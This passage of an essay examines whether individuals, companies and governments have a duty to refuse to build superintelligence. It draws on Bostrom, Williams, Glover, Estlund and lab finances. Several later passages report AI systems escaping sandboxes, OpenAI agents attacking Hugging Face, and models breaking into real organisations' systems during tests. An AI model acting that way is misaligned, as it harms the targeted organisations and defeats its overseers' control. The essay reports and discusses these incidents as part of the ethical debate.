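4. If the people were simulations running on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible, whoever has it, should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

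Someone who accepts this reasoning could support a very long pause, but not necessarily a permanent refusal. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. A permanent ban might be such a catastrophe, though people could perhaps still settle the galaxy slowly without superintelligence.

Waiting is also less attractive if something else might wipe us out first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against such dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity", and added that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more.

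Bostrom wrote in 2003 that utilitarians who care only about people who exist, or will exist anyway, should put more emphasis on speed, because those people have to survive long enough to benefit. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops that argument more than it reverses his position. He had planned to include future generations as well, but he explains in a preface that he put this off and might never get to it. Häggström finds this irresponsible, because politicians may read the part that favours haste, and it could be too late by the time Bostrom writes the rest.

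How much we would lose by refusing to build superintelligence depends on whose interests count. If only people alive today matter, a delay of a few years may be worth it, but a permanent refusal almost certainly isn't. If all possible future people matter equally, even a delay of centuries is a small loss, provided that it makes extinction less likely and eventually ends.

### Cures without superintelligence

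The calculation so far gives superintelligence the credit for every life it would save, even if people could have saved some of them in other ways. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, reject the choice between "now or never". They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. Until it can do so safely, they recommend three other ways to help the dying:

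- ordinary medical research, such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines;
- narrowly focused AI that speeds up this research;
- preserving people's brains after death until medicine can revive them.

Supporters of refusal claim that it gives the sick a better chance, since a superintelligence built in a hurry would kill the same people it was meant to save. They also point out that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

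The claim about the patient's chances depends on how likely superintelligence is to cause disaster. If disaster is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, almost any experimental drug would give a dying woman better odds than superintelligence would. But if superintelligence had a 90% chance of curing her and a 10% chance of killing her, she probably wouldn't find a drug with odds that good.

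Their list is also optimistic. New treatments usually need long trials and then have to reach billions of people, and Bostrom doubts that even AI just short of human level would reduce death rates quickly. In the LessWrong discussion, he adds that longevity research has been slow and that very few people sign up for brain preservation, although he thinks existing methods may already work. Nobody has revived a preserved brain. It may also be hard to keep the AI narrow, because a system that could run a whole programme of medical research might be uncomfortably close to the kind the ban is meant to prevent.

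Still, narrower tools don't have to do everything superintelligence could do. If they prevented half of the deaths it would prevent, delay would lead to half as many deaths. Bostrom gives a more extreme example. If we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, we could wait 50 years for superintelligence at a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today. So anyone who wants a long refusal should also support substantial funding for medical research.

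### Better minds in our place

A few people think extinction would be no great loss if better minds replaced us. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by reward), who asks whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all. He finds it arrogant to assume that our form of intelligence should last forever. They also quote a report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life.

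If these people are right, the calculation above is wrong about how bad extinction would be. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and uses this distinction to classify views on extinction. On "equivalence views", which Torres shares, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. "Further-loss views" also count everything that would be missing afterwards, such as future happiness, art and science. "Pro-extinctionists" think that a world without humans would be better.

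Nearly all writers on the ethics of human extinction agree that killing eight billion people would be terrible. Even David Benatar, who favors extinction, accepts it only if it happens through people choosing not to have children. The hope of creating better minds therefore doesn't justify risking everyone's death.

Torres also shows that people who say they oppose human extinction may mean different things by it. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants with a moral status comparable to ours. Under such definitions, a superintelligence could kill all of us without causing human extinction, as long as it counted as part of humanity itself. A promise to prevent human extinction is much less reassuring if the person making it uses one of these definitions.

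Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about all minds, including artificial ones, and would like humanity to create artificial minds one day. But they doubt a superintelligence built in a hurry would be a worthy successor. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. Soares imagines one that turns galaxies into elaborate puppet shows with nobody watching. If he's right, the people who care most about future minds have a reason to wait.

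A peaceful replacement by happy, conscious machines is harder to object to. If everyone freely stopped having children, equivalence theorists would see nothing bad in it, and further-loss theorists might welcome successors with better lives than ours. Torres quotes a possible answer from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. People value particular friendships, songs and family celebrations, and all of these would disappear with us. Wanting to keep them isn't mere prejudice, just as a parent who wouldn't swap her child for a cleverer one isn't prejudiced against clever children.

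### When a rule gives way

Someone who refuses on principle to build superintelligence could accept every figure above and still refuse, because a moral constraint can hold even when obeying it means more people die. Most people think a surgeon must not kill a healthy visitor for his organs, even to save five patients.

A company that declines to build superintelligence resembles this surgeon in that it fails to save people but doesn't kill them. A government that bans everyone from building it prevents others from attempting a rescue, which is usually harder to justify than not attempting one yourself. But the government has a justification if the rescue endangers people who haven't agreed to it, just as a police officer may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd even if the patient inside will die.

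Yet most philosophers who accept constraints don't think those constraints are absolute. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, for example, denies that we should allow a nuclear war to avoid killing one innocent person. On this view, called threshold deontology, a constraint holds until obeying it would have catastrophic consequences. Philosophers don't agree on where the threshold lies. Another legal philosopher, Larry Alexander, objects that any particular number of lives looks arbitrary, since one more endangered person would suddenly make it right to kill.

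If the threshold is simply a number of lives, refusing superintelligence could cross it quickly, because 63 million deaths a year is a catastrophe. But the number of people killed ought to matter too. Launching at a 10% risk means 820 million expected deaths in exchange for saving at most 8.2 billion people from dying of something else, or about ten lives saved for each one lost. A constraint that allowed killing at that ratio would also allow the surgeon to kill her visitor to save ten patients, which most defenders of constraints would reject.

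If the constraint instead gives way at a thousand to one, the same arithmetic implies that a permanent refusal would stop being justified once the risk fell to about 0.1%. At a million to one, the risk would have to fall to one in a million, the level at which Häggström hesitated. The risk would have to be even lower if superintelligence saved fewer people, or if medicine could save most of them without it.

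Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, the critics of nuclear deterrence, would not make an exception to their rule for any ratio of benefit to harm. Someone who held a rule against building superintelligence just as strictly would have to let people keep dying of cancer and old age, even if a machine could cure them all with a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster.

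## Whether "someone else will build it" defeats the duty to refuse

Someone willing to make every sacrifice that refusing to build superintelligence requires could still doubt that her refusal would achieve anything, since a rival might build it a few months later. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark describes a camp of AI safety people who reason this way. They typically say that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so it's better if their own company or country builds it first. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and none of them did.

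Competition might undermine a duty to refuse by making refusal pointless or by making it impossible. The complaint that refusal is pointless is the replaceability argument. An engineer at an AI company could put it like this:

1. I have a duty to refuse to build superintelligence only if my refusal would make the outcome better.
2. If I refuse, somebody else will build the same thing, about as soon and about as safely.
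3. So my refusal wouldn't make the outcome better.
4. So I have no duty to refuse.

Companies and countries can use the same argument, but its second premise is a factual claim that is much more plausible for some of them than for others. A laboratory can usually find another engineer, but a leading laboratory is harder to replace. Before Anthropic's stock-market launch, its co-founder Tom Brown told investors about discoveries called "compute multipliers", according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026). A multiplier of four lets the company train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. If Anthropic stopped, a rival without some of these discoveries would need time to make them. A company can't easily tell investors that nobody else has its know-how while telling everyone else that a rival would build the same thing anyway.

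The premise is false for humanity as a whole, because if everyone refused there would be nobody left to build it.

The first premise is a moral claim. Anyone who accepts a constraint against building superintelligence will reject this premise, because a constraint applies to her own actions, whatever others do. But many people who don't normally judge acts only by their results are still tempted by the premise, so it's worth testing on simpler cases.

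### A chemist and a hundred bandits

The best-known case comes from *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and no job. His wife works to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the post will go to someone with no scruples who will do the research faster.

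So George's refusal would speed up research that he hates. A utilitarian will tell him to take the job, and Williams objects that she will find the answer obvious. Williams thinks she overlooks the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. She treats George's convictions as one more item to add up, although he has built his life around them. If he has to drop them whenever somebody else's plans change the sum, other people control how he lives.

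This is a good reason to let George refuse, but a weaker reason to say that he must, and it gets weaker as the stakes rise. If taking the job would let George delay the research long enough to save a city, refusing in order to stay true to himself would look self-indulgent. Williams accepted something similar in a companion case. Soldiers will shoot twenty captives unless Jim, a traveller in South America, shoots one himself to save the other nineteen. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, though he again objected to calling it obvious.

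The older chemist also knows exactly what will happen if George says no, which no real recruiter knows. In practice, the person who warns you about a keener rival is often trying to recruit you. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, as saying he sometimes saw "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" there. He thought it could help people justify pushing ahead.

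Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) describes a hundred armed bandits who come to a village where a hundred people are having lunch. Each bandit steals one lunch. The bandits later start to worry about the morality of this, so on the next raid they change their method. Each bowl contains a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim that he has harmed no one, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover answers that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a larger one. Each bandit has taken a hundredth of a lunch from a hundred people, which is as bad as stealing one lunch.

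The same calculation gives alarming results for AI. If 5,000 people contributed equally to a project with a 10% risk of killing everyone, each person's share of the 820 million expected deaths would be 164,000. Real contributions vary, but even someone who did a hundredth of the average would account for more than 1,600 expected deaths.

The bean example doesn't rebut the replaceability argument, though, because a bandit who stays at home leaves every villager one bean. Suppose a hundred-and-first bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anybody who drops out. Then staying at home saves no beans. Glover was sympathetic to judging acts by their results, and he took the excuse that someone else would do it seriously when it was true. But he pointed out that people who use it tend to forget side effects, such as the example they set. If one bandit refuses, the next may find it easier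 to refuse.

Most of us would blame the bandit who took part even if his replacement was waiting. Christopher Kutz's explanation, in *Complicity* (2000), is that people who intentionally take part in a shared project are accountable for what they do together, whatever difference each of them makes. His main example is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part and hardly any could have changed the result by staying on the ground. If Kutz is right, an engineer who knowingly helps to build something that nobody should build is partly responsible for it, even if a hundred applicants want her job.

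Someone who says her work makes no difference may mean that it makes only a small one, and the example of the beans is a good reply to that. If she means it makes none at all, she still has to answer the objection that she is complicit.

Complicity can't show that building superintelligence is wrong, because it only distributes responsibility for a project that is wrong for some other reason. It also doesn't provide a way to decide whose contributions are too minor to matter, since the company's cooks and paying customers contribute too. And doing good sometimes requires taking part in a wrongful project. Oskar Schindler joined the Nazi party and ran an armaments factory, which he used to save more than a thousand Jews. Few people would say that he should have refused to take part.

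Small differences can also do harm as well as good. Suppose a researcher's resignation delays superintelligence by one hour. On the assumptions most favourable to hurrying, about 7,200 people whom superintelligence would have saved die in that hour. To make up for this, her resignation would have to reduce the risk of extinction by almost one in a million. It might do that, or much more, but nobody could ever measure it, so a refuser who justifies her choice only by its results can't be confident that she is improving them.

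### Joining a laboratory to make it safer

People who take safety jobs at AI companies think they make a difference. Their strongest argument is that the company will build advanced AI with or without them, and that it has the models safety researchers most need to study. A researcher inside the company can find a fault before it releases the system to millions of people. If she discovers a better alignment method, other companies can copy it. She can also speak with more authority than an outsider if something goes wrong.

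When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Hubinger stayed at the company, and if nobody has a plan, it's reasonable to want capable people looking for one.

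Even Coxon told an audience at Stanford in November that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave Anthropic. He said he might have had more impact by "staying and doing safety research", and NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he didn't rule out going back. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* says he had joined the company because of its reputation for safety, and that he moved from training models to safety research a week before he resigned.

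Anyone who argues that a laboratory could easily replace her as a builder, but not as a safety researcher, needs to explain the difference. The reason may be that many talented people want to make AI more powerful and very few want to make it safe. But this would justify taking only a safety job, and only at a company that would otherwise do the safety work badly or not at all.

The case for working on the inside is much weaker for people who do pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, images and code. Coxon spent nearly all of his career on it. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a former colleague says that "Jacob is building the brain" and that someone else then trains it to behave. A friend once urged Coxon to stop because pretraining could be dangerous for the world, but he carried on.

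Safety researchers can also do harm by making a dangerous project respectable. A company that employs famous ones can more easily reassure customers, regulators and potential recruits. One commenter on Tegmark's post asks whether alignment research is worth doing "even though it might provide cover for racing". Another claims, without offering evidence, that almost everyone who professes to do alignment work while opposing the race really supports it. A third used to want to build superintelligence "before someone evil" did, but gave that up after realizing how hard alignment is. He still works on alignment because he suspects that attempts to stop the race will fail.

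The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work could be dangerous even if it succeeds for a while. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk, which will improve her grip. If you refuse, she'll soon fall and perhaps break a bone. If you give it to her, she'll climb higher and die. So you should keep the chalk. Their argument about AI has the same form:

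1. An AI system will have a safety failure at some point. They suggest counting only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety work makes us expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails, because it postpones the failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.
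5. So we shouldn't do safety work.

They offer this as a puzzle and find it surprisingly hard to solve. The puzzle doesn't apply to locking your front door, because a lock doesn't help burglars become more powerful.

An optimist can reject the first premise and say that safety might improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it, because safety has to be nearly perfect and each further step towards perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage doesn't require precision. Safety measures also depend on regulators, programmers and off switches, all of which can fail. Even if safety keeps pace with danger on average, danger will sometimes get ahead, and the later this happens, the more harm it will do.

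Someone might accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as medicines against a virus that an AI is about to spread. But they think limiting a catastrophe is even harder than preventing one, and any deaths would be permanent.

A better reply is that the argument covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you should obviously save it, even though the first attack will then be on the town. They accept this but argue that an early AI disaster might prevent a later one, just as the destruction of the village might make the town improve its defences.

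That makes the argument depend on whether a small disaster would persuade people to stop. Suppose safety work cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, but also prevents an early accident that would have killed 10,000 people. 10,000 deaths are few compared with extinction, so skipping the safety work is better only if the accident would have had more than a 50% chance of making everybody stop for good.

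The evidence so far gives some support to both sides. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died, so the attack fell far short of the 10,000-death standard for a failure, but Coxon thinks such "warning shots" have made agreements between American laboratories to slow down more likely. Even so, the laboratories were still building more powerful models in November. A worse accident might have a greater effect, but it seems unlikely to stop everyone permanently.

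If a climber is certain to fall, the obvious advice is to climb down, which the choice between giving and withholding chalk also leaves out. Supporters of a halt recommend the equivalent for AI, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their argument. For someone considering a safety job, the useful part of the argument is the question of whether the company would use her successful work to make the same systems safer or to build more powerful ones than it would otherwise have dared to.

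### Three people who refused

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for one of his wartime reports. Wiener refused, and in January 1947 *The Atlantic* published his letter as *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that guided missiles could only be useful for killing foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that he didn't expect to publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

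Wiener admitted that the man could get the report from someone else with enough effort, so his refusal was only a "pro forma" protest, but he was glad of the chance to raise the moral question. He accepted the factual premise of the replaceability argument and refused anyway. In the letter, he doesn't make his refusal depend on whether the Soviet Union was building missiles. His war work shows that he wasn't an absolute pacifist, but he refused to help with these weapons on principle.

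Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, refused for almost the opposite reason. He joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb and thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve. He would presumably have stayed if the Germans had been close to a bomb, so his refusal depended on what a rival was doing.

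Hardly anyone followed Rotblat in leaving the bomb project. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that his colleagues most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason for staying. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. The project had begun because of a rival, but it continued after there no longer was one. Anyone building superintelligence because of China should therefore decide now what evidence about China would make them stop, and preferably tell others.

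Coxon gave his reasons in a thread on X on September 8, 2026. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed no one else would act responsibly, so they had to build superintelligence themselves. He called this a "hubristic gamble", and asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

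IBTimes Australia reports that his first thought was "I can't be part of this anymore", and that he concluded only afterwards that his resignation might do some good. So he began with something like complicity and added an argument about results. His charge was also milder than the thread suggests. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later.

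In November he added that a chart of Anthropic's training efficiency had been "an important factor" in his decision, as Infobae reports in Spanish. The chart's vertical axis has no numbers, and its points are illustrative according to a footnote, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a good reason to leave.

Coxon's refusal is mostly conditional. He supports AI in general, and in the thread he suggested agreements between companies and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. But he has also made at least one demand without mentioning rivals. "Anthropic should refuse to do RSI," he said outside its headquarters in November, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems autonomously building their own successors.

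He used a version of the no-difference argument himself. He had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. When a Stanford professor asked why he didn't give them up, he agreed that they were "blood money" and said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. NDTV also quotes him as saying, "I like money, bro." A few days later he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organizations. His first answer was poor, because the money could make a difference to whoever received it.

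It's harder to say what his resignation achieved. Anthropic has presumably found someone else to do his work. But his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and within days the leaders of rival laboratories publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Coxon can't take all the credit, because the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed people and Anthropic disclosed another hacking incident by its own models in the same week. Other researchers had resigned over safety before him, with far less effect.

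Still, the replaceability argument covers only the work a refuser would have done, not how her refusal might influence other people. Rotblat lost most of that influence in 1944 because he agreed to tell colleagues he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. Wiener and Coxon refused in public. Tegmark has tried to make this easier for people who fear for their jobs by inviting them to sign the Statement on condition that, say, ten colleagues sign too.

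### Can't stop or won't stop

A laboratory's leaders may accept all this and say that competition leaves them no choice. The idea that you can't have a duty to do the impossible goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, and philosophers abbreviate it to "ought implies can". If I can't swim, I have no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though I may have a duty to shout for help. The argument against a duty to refuse would be:

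1. If a company ought to stop building superintelligence, it can stop.
2. No company can stop while its rivals continue.
3. So no company ought to stop while its rivals continue.

The second premise is false if taken literally, because a company can stop a training run by switching off the computers. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were pausing some evaluations after their models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. Pausing a few tests is much easier than giving up superintelligence, but two competitors still chose to stop something.

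A company can't ensure on its own that nobody builds superintelligence, so "ought implies can" releases it from any duty to guarantee that. But the principle doesn't remove a duty not to build superintelligence itself, because a company can nearly always fulfil a duty not to do something by doing nothing.

When a chief executive says that she can't stop, she usually means that she would lose too much by stopping. Investors might leave, and the board might replace her with someone who would carry on. These losses are real, and a large enough loss can sometimes excuse a person from a duty. We don't expect a passer-by to run into a burning house, for example. But we expect people to sacrifice more to avoid endangering others than to rescue them, and losing market share is a poor excuse for risking people's lives. If the board would overrule her, she can still resign.

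David Estlund, a political philosopher at Brown University, distinguishes being unable to do something from being unwilling to do it. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), he points out that he is extremely unlikely to dance like a chicken in the middle of a lecture, but perfectly able to do so. Similarly, a man who dumps his rubbish by the road is still to blame even if he is too selfish to bring himself to do anything else, because if selfishness counted as inability, the worst people would have the fewest duties.

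Estlund treats people differently if they can't make themselves act, for example because of a severe phobia. The leaders of AI companies don't seem to be in this position. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits on their models' capabilities until researchers can understand and monitor the models better. Sam Altman said he hoped the field could agree, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. A company that would stop at a limit if the others did is able to stop, but doesn't want to be the only one.

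Estlund gives a harder case in *Utopophobia* (2020). A patient will die without an operation that requires one surgeon, Slice, to cut and another, Patch, to stitch the wound. If Slice cuts and Patch doesn't turn up, the patient will die in greater pain. Each surgeon intends to play golf whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut because Patch won't be there, and Patch has no reason to come because Slice won't cut. Each has an excuse, but the patient dies because both went golfing when together they could have saved him.

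Two AI companies could excuse each other in the same way, each saying that stopping would do no good because the other won't stop. Estlund's case suggests that something has gone badly wrong between them even if each is right about the other, but it doesn't excuse building. Slice is right not to operate alone because cutting would hurt the patient, whereas a company that stops alone hurts nobody. At worst, it fails to prevent the harm its rival does, while if it carries on, it adds a danger of its own.

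The surgeons' excuses also depend on neither having tried to persuade the other. Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* (2012) helps explain why this matters. It distinguishes hard constraints, which make a proposal impossible, from soft ones, which make it more or less difficult and which people can often change. The laws of logic and physics are hard constraints, while a country's economy, institutions and culture are soft ones. A ban on smoking in Irish pubs would have seemed hopeless in 1980, but the government introduced one in 2004.

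No law of physics requires anyone to build superintelligence, so every obstacle to a halt could in principle be overcome, though the obstacles may be enormous. People who find a duty too difficult to fulfil now may have a duty to make it easier to fulfil later, for example by designing inspections or talking to the rival. Pachocki suggests one modest step of this kind, comparing models by their perplexity, a measure of how well they predict the next piece of text. Companies would then at least know when one of them was approaching a shared limit.

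### Reaching a halt and keeping it

What people will probably do doesn't settle what they ought to do, but it matters a great deal to anyone choosing a policy. In a 1986 example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a new book. He could write the review, but if he accepts the invitation he'll never get round to it. If he declines, the editor will find a less expert reviewer who will finish. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, but an editor who knows him should ask someone else. Similarly, all governments could have a duty to halt superintelligence, yet each could be foolish to rely on a rival that would sign an agreement and then cheat.

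So a proposed halt has to pass two tests before it makes sense as a policy:

- Can people reach it from here? There must be a series of steps from the present situation to the halt. The people who would have to take each step must have the power to take it, and a fair chance of success if they try.
- Would it last? Once in force, the halt must be likely to survive the profits from cheating, the fear that others are cheating, changes of government and better technology, for as long as its purpose requires.

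A halt could be easy to agree on but unlikely to last, or the reverse. Three companies might agree to a voluntary halt in an afternoon and abandon it within a month. A treaty with inspectors in every large data centre might last for decades, but it would be much harder to get. An agreement that looks likely to collapse is also harder to reach, because nobody wants to make a sacrifice for it.

The second test is harder to pass the longer the halt has to last. A halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year will probably collapse within 14 years, and has about an 8% chance of lasting 50. A 90% chance of lasting 50 years would require a yearly risk of only about 0.2%. At any constant yearly risk above zero, a permanent ban will eventually fail. One commenter on Tegmark's post writes that "bans can be lifted", so even people who want a permanent ban can't make it an unbreakable law.

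Failing these tests doesn't by itself make building superintelligence permissible. No country has eliminated burglary or is likely to, but that doesn't entitle anyone to burgle. If it's wrong to impose a serious risk of death on people without their consent, it's still wrong when governments can't agree on a treaty.

Someone who cares only about results might change her mind if a halt were hopeless. But she would still have to show that building is better than everything else she could do, including working for a halt that will probably fail. Suppose the race carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and a campaign has a 5% chance of achieving a halt that removes the risk. The campaign then reduces the risk by one percentage point, which prevents 82 million expected deaths, before accounting for any harm from delay. With that many lives at stake, a campaign can be worth running even if it will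 probably fail, and its probable failure doesn't justify building superintelligence.

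## Commercial incentives to continue

A company that stops building more powerful AI has to explain itself to its investors, its lenders and the people who rely on its models. Anthropic's finances are the best evidence of how hard that would be, because the company had to publish a prospectus before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its founders told investors that they had started it largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If even Anthropic thinks it has to continue, greed is probably not the only reason companies do.

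The pressure works roughly like this:

1. Companies commit money to computing before they know what it will earn.
2. Investors and lenders supply the money because they expect fast growth.
3. A company that stops improving its models loses customers to rivals that don't stop, and then loses funding and staff.
4. So a company will accept a stop only if its rivals stop too.

### From data centres to share prices

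Anthropic has committed to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity it hasn't used yet. In an amended prospectus of November 2, it reported contractual obligations of $895.4 billion and estimated that contracts without fixed amounts could cost up to $175 billion more, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives a narrower figure of at least $417 billion for renting chips and servers. One supplier, SpaceXAI, will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is about $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic's total revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September.

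The company can't cancel most of its cloud contracts, so it would still have to pay for them if it gave up training. It could use the same computers to run its existing models for customers, but only if the customers stayed.

Investors are paying for growth. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to about 45%, which would still be high for almost any other company. In October, some current and prospective investors, whom Reuters didn't name, had just seen some of its financial details and valued it at about $1.5 trillion, down from about $2 trillion a week before, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

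The valuation recovered when the shares began trading on November 19. Anthropic and some existing shareholders had sold $81.3 billion worth at $83 each, and the opening price of $111.50 valued the company at around $2 trillion. That is about 57 times its revenue over the previous year, which makes sense only if people expect the company to grow much more. Google, Amazon, Nvidia and other technology companies invested another $26 billion privately, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Meta also hopes to raise up to $95 billion from investors, and OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027.

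Lenders add to the pressure. Anthropic warns that slower growth could make it default on its financing agreements, because its customers mostly pay for what they use while many of its computing costs are fixed, according to the summary in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

The third step depends on how quickly customers would leave. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak. Many of those customers had switched from an older Claude to a newer one, and might have stayed without the new models. But the research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best paid ones, and the Chinese company Moonshot sells a model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, free models handled more than half of the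 text in August, but Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the money. People pay extra for the best model, and a company that paused alone for six months might no longer have it.

A company that refused to build superintelligence could also lose staff. Their stock options and restricted shares would be worth less if the company stopped growing, and a rival would be glad to hire them.

If every company instead stopped training new models tomorrow, including the makers of free models, Anthropic's customers would have nothing better to switch to, and Anthropic would save the cost of training. It might make more money than it does by racing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. His position makes commercial as well as moral sense, but it gives him no reason to stop first.

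All this makes stopping expensive, though not impossible. Zvi estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. With the money it raised in November, it should have well over $200 billion. If its $895 billion of obligations fell evenly over ten years, it could pay them for more than two years without selling anything. So Anthropic can't honestly claim that a year's pause would bankrupt it. A permanent halt would be harder to afford, because the bills would continue while its models became outdated.

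A halt would also hurt people outside the AI industry. AI stocks have produced nearly three quarters of this year's gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers, so its troubles would spread to them. Pensions would shrink, and governments would have to defend the halt to the voters affected.

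But investors can also slow AI down. Growing doubt about whether the spending will pay off led to a worldwide sell-off of technology shares this autumn. If the money ran out, companies would have to train fewer large models, whatever they thought about safety. This would be a poor substitute for a refusal, since training would probably resume once investors regained confidence.

### Promises and pauses

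In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped the pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Unlike a principled halt, a pause under the new policy therefore depends on rivals. Anthropic is least likely to pause in a close race, when developers have the strongest incentive to skip safety work.

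In Anthropic's defence, withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it under pressure. But outsiders now have good reason to doubt any company's promise to pause, unless the company has also promised to pause when a rival is close behind.

In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic paused evaluations and some training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic wrote in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks after finding that its models had broken into real organizations'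 systems during tests.

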